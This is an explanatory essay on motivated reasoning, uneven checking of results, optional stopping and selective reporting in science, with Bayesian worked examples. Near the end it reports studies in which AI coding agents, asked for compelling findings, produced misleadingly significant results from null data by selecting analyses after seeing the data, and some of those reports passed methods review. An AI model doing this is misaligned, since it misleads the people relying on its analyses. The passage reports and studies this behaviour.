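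Each side's alternative analyses mostly support it. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient standard of significance. Their critics found none in 81 of 84, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute. Much of the disagreement is about how to adjust for the researchers' disciplines, because the gap is small without that adjustment. Borjas and Breznau think it is needed because disciplines differ in both their methods and their politics. Their reason is plausible, but a finding that depends so heavily on one adjustment is weak evidence that ideology affected the estimates.

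Even if the finding is right, it does not show asymmetric search. The data include only the models that teams reported, not how many others they tried or why they abandoned them. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find an appealing result that makes a good story. But a team that tried only one specification could have reported the same estimate. Researchers can record abandoned attempts when the analysts are AI agents, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did with the same immigration question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

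### The charge of the electron

The best-known story about uneven checking comes from "Cargo Cult Science", Richard Feynman's 1974 speech to Caltech graduates. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil, and his value was a little too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements were each slightly higher than the last, until they settled at the correct value. He thought that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's had looked for something wrong with it, and that those who got a number close to his had not looked so hard.

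Feynman was right that Millikan's value was too low and that the accepted value later rose. Millikan's 1913 figure was about 0.6% below the modern one, roughly three times the error he allowed for. But the correction was less gradual than Feynman described. Millikan's figure remained the standard until the late 1920s, when physicists using X-rays and crystals got a noticeably higher one. They discussed the disagreement openly, and new measurements of the viscosity of air in the 1930s helped to explain it. Anyone who had repeated the oil-drop experiment with the old viscosity figure would have got the old answer, however carefully and impartially they checked. Feynman's explanation may still be true, but the published values can't show which physicists went back to look for mistakes.

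The evidence about Millikan himself is better. He wrote that his paper included every drop he had studied over 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left some out. As Jeng recounts, the equipment had clearly failed for some of these drops, and others did not pass consistency checks. Millikan discarded a few only because the charge was too far from the value he believed in.

Jeng also describes a physicist who rechecked a result that was roughly right. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron called the g-factor. They expected it to be 1 and got 1.02, give or take 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. The historian Peter Galison suspects that they had corrected the faults that made their value too high and left alone those that made it too low. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett independently got 2.0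 and 2.3. When he heard about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a less accurate value, between 1.1 and 1.4. Nobody knows whether he would have repeated them if the first results had agreed.

Other cases involve more guesswork. When Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull measured the pressure of light, their result agreed with James Clerk Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later researchers found several mistakes, including logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had made their result disagree with the theory. This is reasonable, but there was no second experiment in which they got a conflicting result and checked it more carefully.

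Larger collections of measurements show that physicists' results tend to cluster. Published values for the speed of light stayed close together for years, then jumped to a new value, sometimes well outside the earlier margins of error. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of the uncertainties in scientific measurements, found that physics results agreed more closely when they were published around the same time, while medical results did not. Uneven checking could cause this clustering, but so could physicists using similar equipment and the same values for other constants, such as the viscosity of air.

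One of Jeng's examples is harder to explain that way. Physicists comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, knew the ratio should be exactly one if all their calibrations were correct. Given their stated margins of error, their results had only a 1 in 200 chance of being as close to one as they were. They may have overstated their margins of error, but they may also have kept correcting their work until they got the answer they expected.

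### Inside working laboratories

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories, where he interviewed scientists and recorded their meetings while they were still deciding what their results meant. In one count that he and his colleagues later published, more than half of all results were unexpected. The scientists usually began by blaming the method. They would repeat the experiment or change the conditions, and if the surprising result kept appearing, they started to look for a new explanation.

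Much of this extra checking is sensible, because experiments in molecular biology often go wrong for mundane reasons. A scientist who revised a theory after every odd result could not keep any theory for long. The retests could also have confirmed the unexpected result, and sometimes they did. The analyst in the tutoring example, by contrast, changed her analysis until the unwelcome result disappeared and then stopped.

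A contaminated sample can produce the expected answer as easily as a surprising one, and scientists who investigate only surprises will miss the contamination when they get the answer they expected. Control experiments help because scientists plan them before they know how the main experiment will turn out, so a control for contamination is run whatever the result. How much extra suspicion a surprise deserves is a separate question, but the scientists Dunbar studied were at least willing to accept a surprising result that survived their checks.

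### Hiding the answer

To counter uneven checking, physicists use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished looking for mistakes. Analysts who don't know whether a result is welcome can't let that affect how carefully they check it. The particle physicists Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman reviewed blind analysis methods in 2005, and in 2015 MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt them.

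One method is to add a secret number to the result, called a hidden offset:

**displayed result = real result + secret number**

Suppose the analyst studying the tutoring scheme had used this method. Her real result is a fall of four points. A computer picks a secret number between −20 and 20, say 11, adds it to her result, and shows her 7. She then finds the school with patchy attendance records and drops it, and the displayed result rises to 8.5. She can see that dropping the school changed the result by 1.5 points, but not whether the scheme now appears to help or harm. She has to decide whether the records are bad enough to justify leaving the school out. Once she has made all such decisions, she finalizes the analysis, and the computer subtracts 11 to reveal a real result of −2.5.

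The secret number has to come from a wide enough range. If it could only be between −1 and 1, a displayed result of −4 would tell her straight away that scores had fallen. There is also a subtler problem. She can still see that dropping the school raised the result, so if she hopes the scheme works, she might keep the changes that raise it and find reasons to reject the others. KTeV, a particle physics experiment that Klein and Roodman discuss, dealt with this by also reversing the sign at random:

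**displayed result = (+1 or −1) × real result + secret number**

The physicists could then see how much each correction mattered, but not in which direction it moved the real answer.

Jeng describes a case in which hiding the answer seems to have made a large difference. William Fairbank and his collaborators were looking for free quarks, which should carry one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. They measured three niobium spheres and got charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, very close to minus one-third, zero and plus one-third. Other groups could not find free quarks, and some physicists suspected that the Fairbank group's expectations had influenced its complicated calculations. The group then added a random offset to its data, redid the calculations and removed the offset. The resulting charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which did not fit the quark model or any other major theory.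 This suggests that the earlier agreement had depended on knowing the answer, though it doesn't reveal which step had gone wrong.

Blind analysis only works if the analysts agree to accept what they find. If they reveal an unwelcome result and then look for mistakes again, they are still checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Blind analysis also makes checking more equal without making it more thorough. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, more than 90% of the applicants missed the problem with the 99s at first, whichever result the mistake gave them. Hiding the results might have closed the small gap between the two groups, but most of the applicants would still have missed the mistake.

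## Would an unbiased reasoner also check surprising results harder?

An unbiased reasoner would often check surprising results harder. If she has good grounds for a belief, a result that contradicts it is more likely to be a mistake than one that agrees with it. A conflicting result can also leave her unsure what to do, which makes another check more useful. Neither reason depends on what she wants to be true. This is the most serious objection to treating asymmetric search as a sign of motivated reasoning. A small calculation shows how large a difference in effort these reasons can justify.

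### A faulty instrument

Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that a water sample contains lead. She tests it with an instrument that has a 10% chance of being faulty. A working instrument gives the right result 95% of the time, while a faulty one gives random results that are right half the time. The table shows the expected outcomes for 10,000 chemists in her position.

| | Instrument reports lead (confirming) | Instrument reports no lead (conflicting) |
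|---|---|---|
| Lead present, instrument sound | 7,695 | 405 |
| Lead present, instrument faulty | 450 | 450 |
| No lead, instrument sound | 45 | 855 |
| No lead, instrument faulty | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 8,240 | 1,760 |

The first number is 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, for the samples that contain lead, meet a sound instrument and get the right answer. The others work the same way. Once the chemist has seen her result, only one column matters to her:

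**chance of a fault after a conflicting result = (450 + 50) / 1,760 ≈ 28%**

**chance of a fault after a confirming result = (450 + 50) / 8,240 ≈ 6%**

The chance that the sample contains lead is (405 + 450) / 1,760, or about 49%, after a conflicting result, and (7,695 + 450) / 8,240, or about 99%, after a confirming one. The conflicting result also nearly triples her estimate of the chance that the instrument is faulty, and the confirming result lowers it, even though she has no stake in the answer.

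Her extra suspicion comes entirely from her prior. If she had started out 50% sure, the two answers would have been equally likely, and the chance of a fault would have stayed at 10% after either. Her suspicion is therefore only as reasonable as her initial 90%. If that number was a hunch, she is doubting a working instrument because of it, even though her arithmetic is correct.

The table has 500 faulty instruments in each column, so chemists who inspect their instruments only after a surprising result will miss half the faults. In 450 of the 500 cases they miss, the instrument happened to give the right answer, so the fault does no harm to the current sample. But the instrument will still be faulty when somebody tests the next sample.

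### What another check is worth

A check is useful only if its outcome could change what the reasoner does. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from a check its value of information. Suppose the chemist has to report either "lead" or "no lead", and the two mistakes are equally bad. After a conflicting result, her best choice is to report "no lead", with only a 51% chance of being right.

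She could test the sample again with a second instrument of the same kind, which is right 90.5% of the time, allowing for possible faults. If it also finds no lead, the chance of lead falls to about 9%. If it finds lead, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 90%. In either case she should accept the second result, which raises her chance of being right from 51% to 90.5%.

After a confirming result, she already has a 99% chance of being right. If a second instrument then found no lead, the two results would again cancel out and leave her 90% sure that there was lead. She would write the same report either way, so a single further test is worth nothing to her.

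The same pattern appears when the chemist can check the original instrument for a fault. Suppose an inspection would show for certain whether it was faulty. After a conflicting result, she would report lead if she found a fault and no lead if she didn't, and her chance of being right would rise from 51% to 74%. After a confirming result, she would report lead whatever the inspection found. An unbiased chemist would therefore check again after a conflicting result and stop after a confirming one, and anyone counting her steps would record an asymmetry.

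This pattern can reverse when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a manufacturer is 90% sure that a climbing rope is safe and tests it with the same kind of instrument. Selling a safe rope earns $10, selling an unsafe one costs $500, and scrapping a rope earns nothing. The manufacturer should sell only if the rope is at least 98% likely to be safe. One good result raises the probability to almost 99%, which is enough to justify selling, but the expected profit is only $4.12. Testing again, and scrapping the rope if the second result is bad, would raise the expected profit to $8.40 before the cost of the test.

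If the first result is bad, a second test is pointless, because even a good result would only bring the probability that the rope is safe back to 90%. So an unbiased manufacturer who expects and wants her ropes to be safe may still retest the good results and accept the bad ones. She and the chemist should retest opposite kinds of results, even though they have the same prior and the same instrument.

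### Thresholds for stopping

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. His sequential test keeps track of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far would be if one hypothesis were true than if the other were. The tester stops when the ratio crosses either of two thresholds and continues while it is between them. For a medical test, the thresholds are approximately:

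**conclude "ill" when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α**

**conclude "healthy" when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α)**

Here α is the share of healthy people the tester accepts misdiagnosing as ill, and β is the share of ill people the tester accepts misdiagnosing as healthy. If one mistake is more serious than the other, α and β should differ, and the two conclusions then need different amounts of evidence.

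Suppose the treatment is a dangerous operation and the disease develops slowly, so next year's screening would probably catch a missed case in time. A doctor might set α at 1% and β at 10%, which puts the thresholds at 90 and roughly 1/10. If each test is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, every "ill" result multiplies the ratio by 19 and every "healthy" result divides it by 19. Testing can then stop after one "healthy" result, but it takes two "ill" results, which bring the ratio to 361, to pass the upper threshold. The patient is therefore right to ask for a second test only if the first result is "ill".

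If the disease is quickly fatal and the treatment is a harmless pill, the doctor should swap the two error rates, starting treatment after one bad result but retesting after a good one. People in the 1992 saliva experiment retested more after bad news, which might have been sensible if they thought a false alarm would be harmful. But they had been told that the deficiency was dangerous, which is a reason to be careful about good news too.

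Economists study a version of Wald's problem in which waiting carries a penalty. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) explains that a person with a definite prior should keep looking only while her confidence lies between two levels. The larger the penalty, the closer together these levels are, and if it is large enough she should decide at once.

Auster and colleagues then consider someone who can't settle on a single prior and judges each choice by its worst case across a range of plausible priors. In one example, the head of a biotech company is looking for proof that a drug works. After a long enough search without success, someone with a single prior would give up. The more cautious executive keeps looking, because the worst case is now that the drug works and she abandons it. She would look to an outsider like someone who can't accept bad news,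 but she hasn't misread any evidence. In the model, she can also stop too early, because she foresees that she would later go on for too long.

### Judging a study by its result

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler made a Bayesian case for being more suspicious of surprising results in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He asked science graduate students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, to assess research reports. Both groups rated reports more highly when the findings agreed with what they already believed. Koehler argued that this could be defensible, because an improbable finding is itself some evidence that the study went wrong, just as an improbable reading is some evidence that a chemist's instrument is faulty.

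It is easy to take this inference too far by counting a prior twice. The chemist's 49% already allows for the chance of a fault, so she would make this mistake if she treated the instrument's now 28% chance of being faulty as a further reason to dismiss its result. A reviewer makes the same mistake if he marks a study down because he doubts its conclusion, then cites the low mark as a reason to reject the conclusion.

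The philosopher Thomas Kelly gave a different defense of extra scrutiny in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He examined why people who disagree can read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart. One reason is that each side looks harder for flaws in the evidence against its own view. Kelly thought this could be reasonable, since scientists also spend more time on results their theories can't explain than on results they can. If the scrutiny reveals a real flaw or a good alternative explanation, the person has learned something relevant and should take it into account.

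A reasoner who finds flaws in opposing studies should also take into account where she looked for them. Suppose she has read five studies that support her view and five that oppose it, and she checks only the opposing ones. Two turn out to be badly flawed, which seems to leave five studies against three. But if the supporting studies are of similar quality, about two of them are probably flawed as well, which would leave three on each side. Kelly's defence supports examining the opposing studies first, but not treating the others as if they had passed the same examination.

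### Why experiments confuse the two

Most experiments on political bias can't distinguish reasonable suspicion from motivated suspicion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise the two most common designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In outcome switching, researchers describe the same study to everyone but give some people a result that suits their politics and others a result that doesn't. In party-cue experiments, everyone reads the same information, but researchers attribute it to a friendly source for some and a hostile source for others.

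Either design isolates motivation only if changing the result or source affects participants solely by changing what they want to believe. Tappin and colleagues argue that it usually changes other things too. Participants often find a result they dislike improbable as well, and they may have reasons other than loyalty to trust their own party's judgement. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the group that gets the unwelcome result often also gets the more surprising one.

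*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) applies this objection to effort. People on opposite sides of politics tend to get their news from different sources, so each side sees different arguments, anecdotes and misleading facts. When they try hard to disprove something, they may be sincerely trying to reconcile it with what else they have read.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* uses a natural mathematical model of people who want to be accurate but also want a particular answer. It shows that each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary unbiased person who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence. The problem is therefore not only poor experimental design.

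A simple version of the idea uses log odds. Suppose a wish adds a fixed amount to a person's confidence:

**log posterior odds = log prior odds + wish + weight of the evidence**

Suppose a second chemist has evidence that justifies being only 50% sure that the sample contains lead. She wants it to contain lead, and this wish multiplies her odds by nine, so she feels 90% sure. After a conflicting result, she puts the chance of a fault at 28% and considers a second test just as worthwhile as the first chemist does. An observer could not tell from their testing which of them was biased, and would have to ask how each became 90% sure.

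The result is an equal problem for the unbiased explanation, because if any motivated person has a Bayesian equivalent, showing that a pattern of beliefs fits Bayes' theorem is not good evidence that motives played no part. The objection to motivated reasoning also depends on how the wish affects beliefs. A wish that adds a fixed amount to the log odds can look the same as a different prior, but one that changes how someone reads particular pieces of evidence might leave traces that a prior would not.

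### Attempts to separate desire from expectation

Peter Ditto and his colleagues looked for such traces in *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998). In one experiment, participants read another student's evaluation of them, which was either flattering or unflattering. Some learned that the student had been free to write what she thought, and others that she had been told what kind of evaluation to write. Participants who received an unflattering evaluation considered whether she had been free to choose when they judged what she thought of them. Those who received a flattering one tended to believe that she liked them either way.

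An unbiased person who expected to be liked would show something like this apparent double standard, because the quality of evidence matters more when the evidence conflicts with a prior. After a conflicting result, the first chemist should be 32% sure of lead if she knows the instrument is sound and 90% sure if she knows it is faulty, a gap of 58 percentage points. After a confirming result, the figures are 99% and 90%, a gap of nine points. The 1998 experiment is good evidence that people think more carefully about evidence they dislike, but weaker evidence that the dislike is the cause.

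*Spontaneous Skepticism* (Ditto, Munro and colleagues, 2003) examined how motivation and expectation together affect people's reactions to good and bad medical diagnoses. People tried harder to disprove unfavourable test results. Jettinghoff nevertheless includes this work among the studies in which an unbiased person might show the same extra scrutiny. Comparing a bad result with an equally rare good result from the same test is one way to deal with expectation, since equally rare results deserve equal suspicion. But good and bad diagnoses can also have unequal consequences, which under Wald's thresholds can justify unequal checking even when the results are equally likely.

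Another approach is to create the preference in the laboratory. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000), a study of consumers, describes two experiments in which researchers manipulated how much participants preferred a brand, then showed them a message that agreed or disagreed with that preference. Participants processed the message more systematically when it disagreed. Because the preference was created in the laboratory, differences in what participants had read over the years could not explain the result. But the result may not isolate the effect of desire if the researchers created the preference by telling participants good things about the brand, because that would also give them reasons to expect it to be good.

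Some experiments remove the difference in expectation. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one by the economist Michael Thaler. Thaler asked people for a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the truth was above or below their guess, without knowing whether the message was reliable. Since they found both messages equally plausible, they had no reason to trust one more than the other. They still put more trust in messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

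In another study that Little and Nunnari mention, Lilley and Wheaton gave people information either as a fact or as a hypothesis. A person's prior should be the same in both cases, but only the fact can be bad news. People changed their beliefs less in response to the fact, especially when it was unfavourable. Exley and Kessler found that people make basic addition errors when the wrong total supports a more pleasant belief.

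Gesiarz and colleagues' factory game is the most relevant of these designs to search effort, because players tended to stop sooner when they reached the answer they wanted, and neither a prior nor unequal costs could justify this. Together with Thaler's experiment, it is good evidence that desire can affect both how people judge evidence and when they stop gathering it. But the two experiments don't show that desire explains the asymmetry in studies where expectations and costs also differ.

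Celniker and Ditto's comparison of people who did and did not know a study's results is less decisive. According to Jettinghoff, participants consistently rated the same methods as more rigorous when they did not know the results. No report describes everything, so a surprising result might reasonably make a reader suspect a mistake that the researchers did not mention. If a report did describe the method fully, it is hard to see why the result should change anyone's opinion of it.

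### Accepting weak evidence

The Bayesian objection mainly explains why people doubt evidence they dislike. It doesn't explain as well why they would accept poor evidence they like, and Jettinghoff tested whether they do. In his first study, 445 Americans read about a public meeting on whether to ban concealed handguns. Some read about an economist who had compared crime in several hundred cities, and others about a doctor who had witnessed a single shooting in a shop. In one version of the doctor's story, a man licensed to carry a gun shot the shop assistant, and in the other a licensed shop assistant shot an armed attacker.

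Jettinghoff asked participants whether, regardless of their own position, a logical truth-seeker would consider the testimony as evidence. About 94% said yes when the testimony matched their attitude to guns, compared with 75% when it did not. The difference appeared for both the doctor's story and the economist's study. Jettinghoff argues that no prior could justify the difference for the story, because one shooting provides almost no evidence about the effect of a national or local policy, whichever side it favours.

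Jettinghoff was cautious about the study because, oddly, participants accepted the anecdote almost as readily as the research (79% and 88%), and the difference could have been due to chance. Some participants may have been judging whether the doctor's story was believable, and a prior can reasonably affect that. A story that fits what someone already knows may make its teller seem more reliable, just as the confirming result in the lead example raises the chance that the instrument is sound from 90% to 94%. Attitudes to guns also combine what people want with what they think is true, so the study does not fully separate the two.

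In the next three studies, Jettinghoff again found that people counted anecdotes and non-experts' opinions as evidence when they liked the conclusion. In a later study in the thesis, people who approved of letting social and emotional considerations influence their beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while people who disapproved did not. If the bias came only from prior knowledge, it is not obvious why it would depend on whether people approved of such influence.

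These studies show that people can be too lenient as well as too suspicious. Counting further steps could easily miss the leniency, because someone who accepts a convenient anecdote does no more work than someone who accepts a good study.

### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari's own experiments rely on the fact that the order in which an unbiased person receives the same evidence should not affect her final belief. On the logarithmic scale, she adds up the weights of the evidence, and the order doesn't change the sum. A motive can make the order matter if it affects how she interprets later evidence. Someone who learns that her party supports a policy might then dismiss arguments against it that she would have taken seriously before.

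In the first experiment, participants considered real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers randomly varied which party's endorsements each person saw, and whether the endorsements came before or after a reason to vote for or against the proposition. Participants found reasons more persuasive when they matched their existing opinion or their party's apparent position. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But seeing the endorsement first did not increase its influence, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. Many earlier studies had used differences in persuasiveness ratings as evidence of bias, but here the ratings differed without any sign that a motive had changed how people processed the information.

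The second experiment replaced party endorsements with an assignment to argue for or against the proposition. Arguing in favour rather than against raised people's stated support for the proposition by about 7% when they learned their side only after reading the information, and by nearly 12% when they knew it from the start. The extra effect must have arisen while they were reading. The beliefs participants reported as they read drifted gradually towards their assigned side, which explained about half of this extra effect.

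This is evidence that having a case to make can change how people read. It doesn't show whether it also changes how long they investigate, because everyone received the same information and nobody could look for more. Changing the order also wouldn't reveal a wish that simply adds a fixed amount to the log odds, since it would add the same amount whether it came first or last. The lack of an effect in the first experiment is evidence against the idea that party loyalty distorts how people process arguments, but loyalty could still affect belief in other ways.

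The more informative experiments all had to control or vary something besides the result, such as how likely each answer was, what a mistake would cost or when participants learned which side they were on. A difference in effort on its own shows only that a reasoner reacts to conflict. It could come from the chemist with a well-founded prior, the chemist who wants to find lead, the patient facing a dangerous operation or the executive who can't settle on a prior.

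## Does uneven stopping distort the conclusion?

Uneven stopping does not distort the conclusion by itself. A reasoner who keeps all her evidence and weighs it correctly can stop whenever she likes, even if she always stops at a welcome result. Forgetting or hiding earlier results does distort the conclusion, and an analyst with no preference for either answer can do as much harm this way as a biased one.

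Statisticians have studied this problem as optional stopping, which means looking at the results so far to decide whether to gather more data.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

The philosopher Kevin Dorst explains the main idea with a coin in *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*. The coin is either fair or has a 70% chance of landing heads, and an observer thinks these are equally likely. She should therefore expect heads with a probability of 60%. Heads would lower her confidence that the coin is fair to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. On average, her confidence stays where it started:

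**0.60 × 41.7% + 0.40 × 62.5% = 50%**

The expected posterior equals the prior, which is called the martingale property. If she expected the toss to make her more confident on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

Suppose she wants the coin to be fair, so she stops if the first toss is tails but tosses again if it is heads. She has a 40% chance of stopping at once, a 23% chance of getting heads then tails, and a 37% chance of getting two heads. Her average confidence is still the same:

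**0.40 × 62.5% + 0.23 × 54.3% + 0.37 × 33.8% = 50%**

About 63% of the time, she will end up thinking that the coin is probably fair, compared with 40% if she always stopped after one toss. But a second head leaves her more doubtful that it is fair than a single toss could. Someone who heard only which way she leaned might get the wrong impression, but her confidence is still accurate. When she ends up 62.5% sure that the coin is fair, it is fair 62.5% of the time.

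*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes simulations that the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder ran in 2014 to check this. Each of his 40,000 simulated experiments stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or after 25 observations. The final odds were as accurate as they would have been with a fixed number of observations.

A determined reasoner might still hope to keep going until she is nearly certain of something false. In 1963, the statistician D. Kerridge proved a limit on how often this can work. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, gives a short proof of a general version:

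**chance of ever reaching confidence c in a falsehood ≤ prior odds on the falsehood × (1 − c) / c**

Someone who starts at even odds on a false claim has at most a 1 in 19 chance (0.05 / 0.95) of ever becoming 95% sure of it. To become that sure, she needs to see a run of evidence that would be at least 19 times as probable if the claim were true as it is given that the claim is false. The probabilities of all such runs would add up to at most 1 if the claim were true, so they add up to at most 1/19 given that it is false. The limit is higher if she already leans toward the claim, reaching 3 in 19 if she starts out 75% sure.

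In the factory game, for example, a player in the telephone factory could refuse to answer until televisions were ahead by eight. That lead would make him 96% sure of the wrong answer, but he would reach it only about 4% of the time. Otherwise he would wait forever.

P-values offer no such protection. As Fowlie points out, a researcher who keeps sampling can eventually get a p-value as small as she likes, even if there is no effect.

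### When the guarantee fails

In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld set out conditions under which nobody can reason to a foregone conclusion, that is, design an investigation that is sure to convince them of something whether or not it is true. Their result depends on probabilities being countably additive, which roughly means that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true.

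Some priors used in practice don't meet this condition. An "improper" prior might give equal weight to every possible effect size, however large, so the total weight is infinite instead of 1. If an analyst uses this prior and the true effect is zero, chance fluctuations in normally distributed data will eventually make her 95% sure that the effect is positive, and she can stop then.

The guarantee also assumes that the prior describes what the reasoner believes. De Heide and Grünwald show that this often isn't true of the default priors that researchers use for convenience. Under one standard prior for a coin's bias, a coin that lands the same way at least 99% of the time is about ten times more likely than one that is almost exactly fair. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the coin is that lopsided and loses a dollar if it is almost fair. De Heide and Grünwald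 offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most refused. For these people, the guarantee applies only on average across a set of coins that they don't expect to meet. In simulations with particular, realistic effects, optional stopping made the conclusions less accurate.

The model can also be wrong. If an analyst considers only two possible values for a coin's bias and neither is correct, the evidence may swing back and forth between them. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes a case in which the evidence can overwhelmingly favor one value and later the other. An analyst could then reach either conclusion by choosing when to stop.

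In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that the martingale property can fail even for rational people if the evidence is ambiguous. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters. A player who finds a word knows that the puzzle has a solution, but one who doesn't find a word can't be sure whether there is no solution or she missed it.

Suppose half of all word puzzles have a solution, and a solver finds half of the solutions that exist. She will then find a word in a quarter of the puzzles and become certain that those have solutions. In the rest, her confidence that there is a solution should fall from 50% to 33%, which keeps her average at 50%. But if she is unsure how good she is at these puzzles, she might lower it only to 45%. Her average confidence would then rise to almost 59%, and after many puzzles she would wrongly conclude that most had solutions. Dorst thinks each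 step can be reasonable, because searching makes her more accurate on average than not searching.

Looking for flaws in a study is similar. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against the study, while finding none could mean that the study is sound or that the reader missed something. A reader who examines only unwelcome studies, and gives too little credit to those that survive, will drift towards the conclusion she wants, even if she remembers every check.

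### Five tries, one report

Much larger distortions arise when an analyst reports only the analysis that worked. If each independent try has a probability q of giving the wanted answer, then

**chance of getting it at least once in k tries = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

Suppose a tutoring scheme has no effect, but each analysis has a 30% chance of making it look successful. An analyst who tries up to five times and stops at the first success will get the answer he wants 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If he uses a significance test with a 5% false-positive rate, the figure is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

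Suppose also that each analysis would have an 80% chance of showing success if the scheme worked, and that the analyst and his reader both start from even odds. If he gets four failures and then a success, he should be less than 2% sure that the scheme works. A reader who sees only the fifth analysis, and thinks it was the only one, will be 73% sure. If she knew his stopping rule, which was to try up to five times and report only a success, she should be just 55% sure, because he would probably have had a success to report whether or not the scheme worked.

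These calculations assume that the tries are independent, as they might be if each used new data. Reanalysing the same data usually raises the false-positive rate less. If an analyst drops one school out of a hundred, the result will barely change, and a non-significant result will probably stay non-significant. Five identical analyses have the same 5% false-positive rate as one. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who tested up to ten outcomes. The false-positive rate was roughly 40% when the outcomes were unrelated and lower when they were correlated, and larger samples did not reduce it.

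### How researchers made students younger

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how quickly ordinary choices add up. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let an imaginary researcher make four kinds of choice:

- use either of two related outcomes, or their average;
- collect ten more observations per group if the first 20 gave no significant result;
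- adjust for gender in different ways, or not at all;
- drop one of three experimental conditions, or keep them all.

Each choice alone produced a false positive in 7.7% to 12.6% of samples. A researcher who used all four could find a false positive in 60.7% of samples. In another simulation, a researcher started with ten observations per group and tested again after every new one, up to 50. Repeated testing alone gave a false-positive rate of 22%.

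Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which students appeared to become almost a year and a half younger by listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four". The result was statistically significant (p = 0.040). The short version of their report mentioned 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. In the full version, they disclosed that they had used 34 students and three songs, collected many other measures, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

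Everything in the short report was true, and each choice behind it could have seemed reasonable. Simmons and colleagues think that researchers usually convince themselves that the most publishable choice is also the right one. Wanting a particular answer can therefore affect the conclusion without anyone intending to deceive. An analyst who tried several methods out of curiosity and reported only the most striking result would mislead readers just as much.

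### Counting evidence twice, or looking first

An analyst who reports every analysis can still become overconfident if she treats repeated looks at the same data as new evidence. Suppose a dataset multiplies the odds of a claim by four, which should take her from 50% to 80% confidence. If she analyses it in three slightly different ways and counts each result separately, she will multiply the odds by 64 and become more than 98% sure. This mistake is easy to make after an unwelcome result, because each reanalysis can feel like another confirmation that the result was wrong.

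Selection can also happen before the first test. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an AI agent studying how a minimum wage affects employment. The agent might see a larger change among teenagers than among adults in the data, and then test only the teenagers. There would be no discarded tests to count, but the p-value would still be misleading because the same data had influenced the choice of test.

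Gunsilius and colleagues gave four advanced agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reports were statistically significant. The agents sometimes tried to correct for running several analyses, but these corrections weren't enough because the data had also influenced which analyses they ran. A request for a compelling finding encourages selection, so these figures don't show how often agents mislead people under neutral instructions.

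Reviewers may not notice the selection. In Miao and colleagues' study, many of the final reports that matched an agent's assigned beliefs passed a review of their methods. A reviewer can judge whether one specification is defensible without knowing how many others the agent tried.

Simmons and colleagues recommend disclosure. Before collecting data, researchers should decide when they will stop. They should then list everything they measured and also report the results without any exclusions or adjustments. Simmons and colleagues reject Bayesian statistics as a solution because it would give researchers even more analyses and priors to choose from. A Bayesian who reports only her favourite analysis loses the protection of the martingale property.

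Another remedy is a measure of evidence that allows for optional stopping. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops one called an e-value. When there is no effect, a suitable e-value averages no more than 1, no matter when the researcher stops. If she claims an effect only when the e-value reaches 20, she will wrongly claim one at most 5% of the time when there is none, for much the same reason that Kerridge's limit holds. But if she calculates e-values for several outcomes and reports only the largest, she loses this protection.

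Selective reporting may do less damage to a whole field than to a single paper. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used text-mining to look for signs that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant. They found that the practice was widespread, but its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects scientists were studying. They concluded that it probably does not drastically change the consensus from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. This is less reassuring for questions that only one or two studies have examined.

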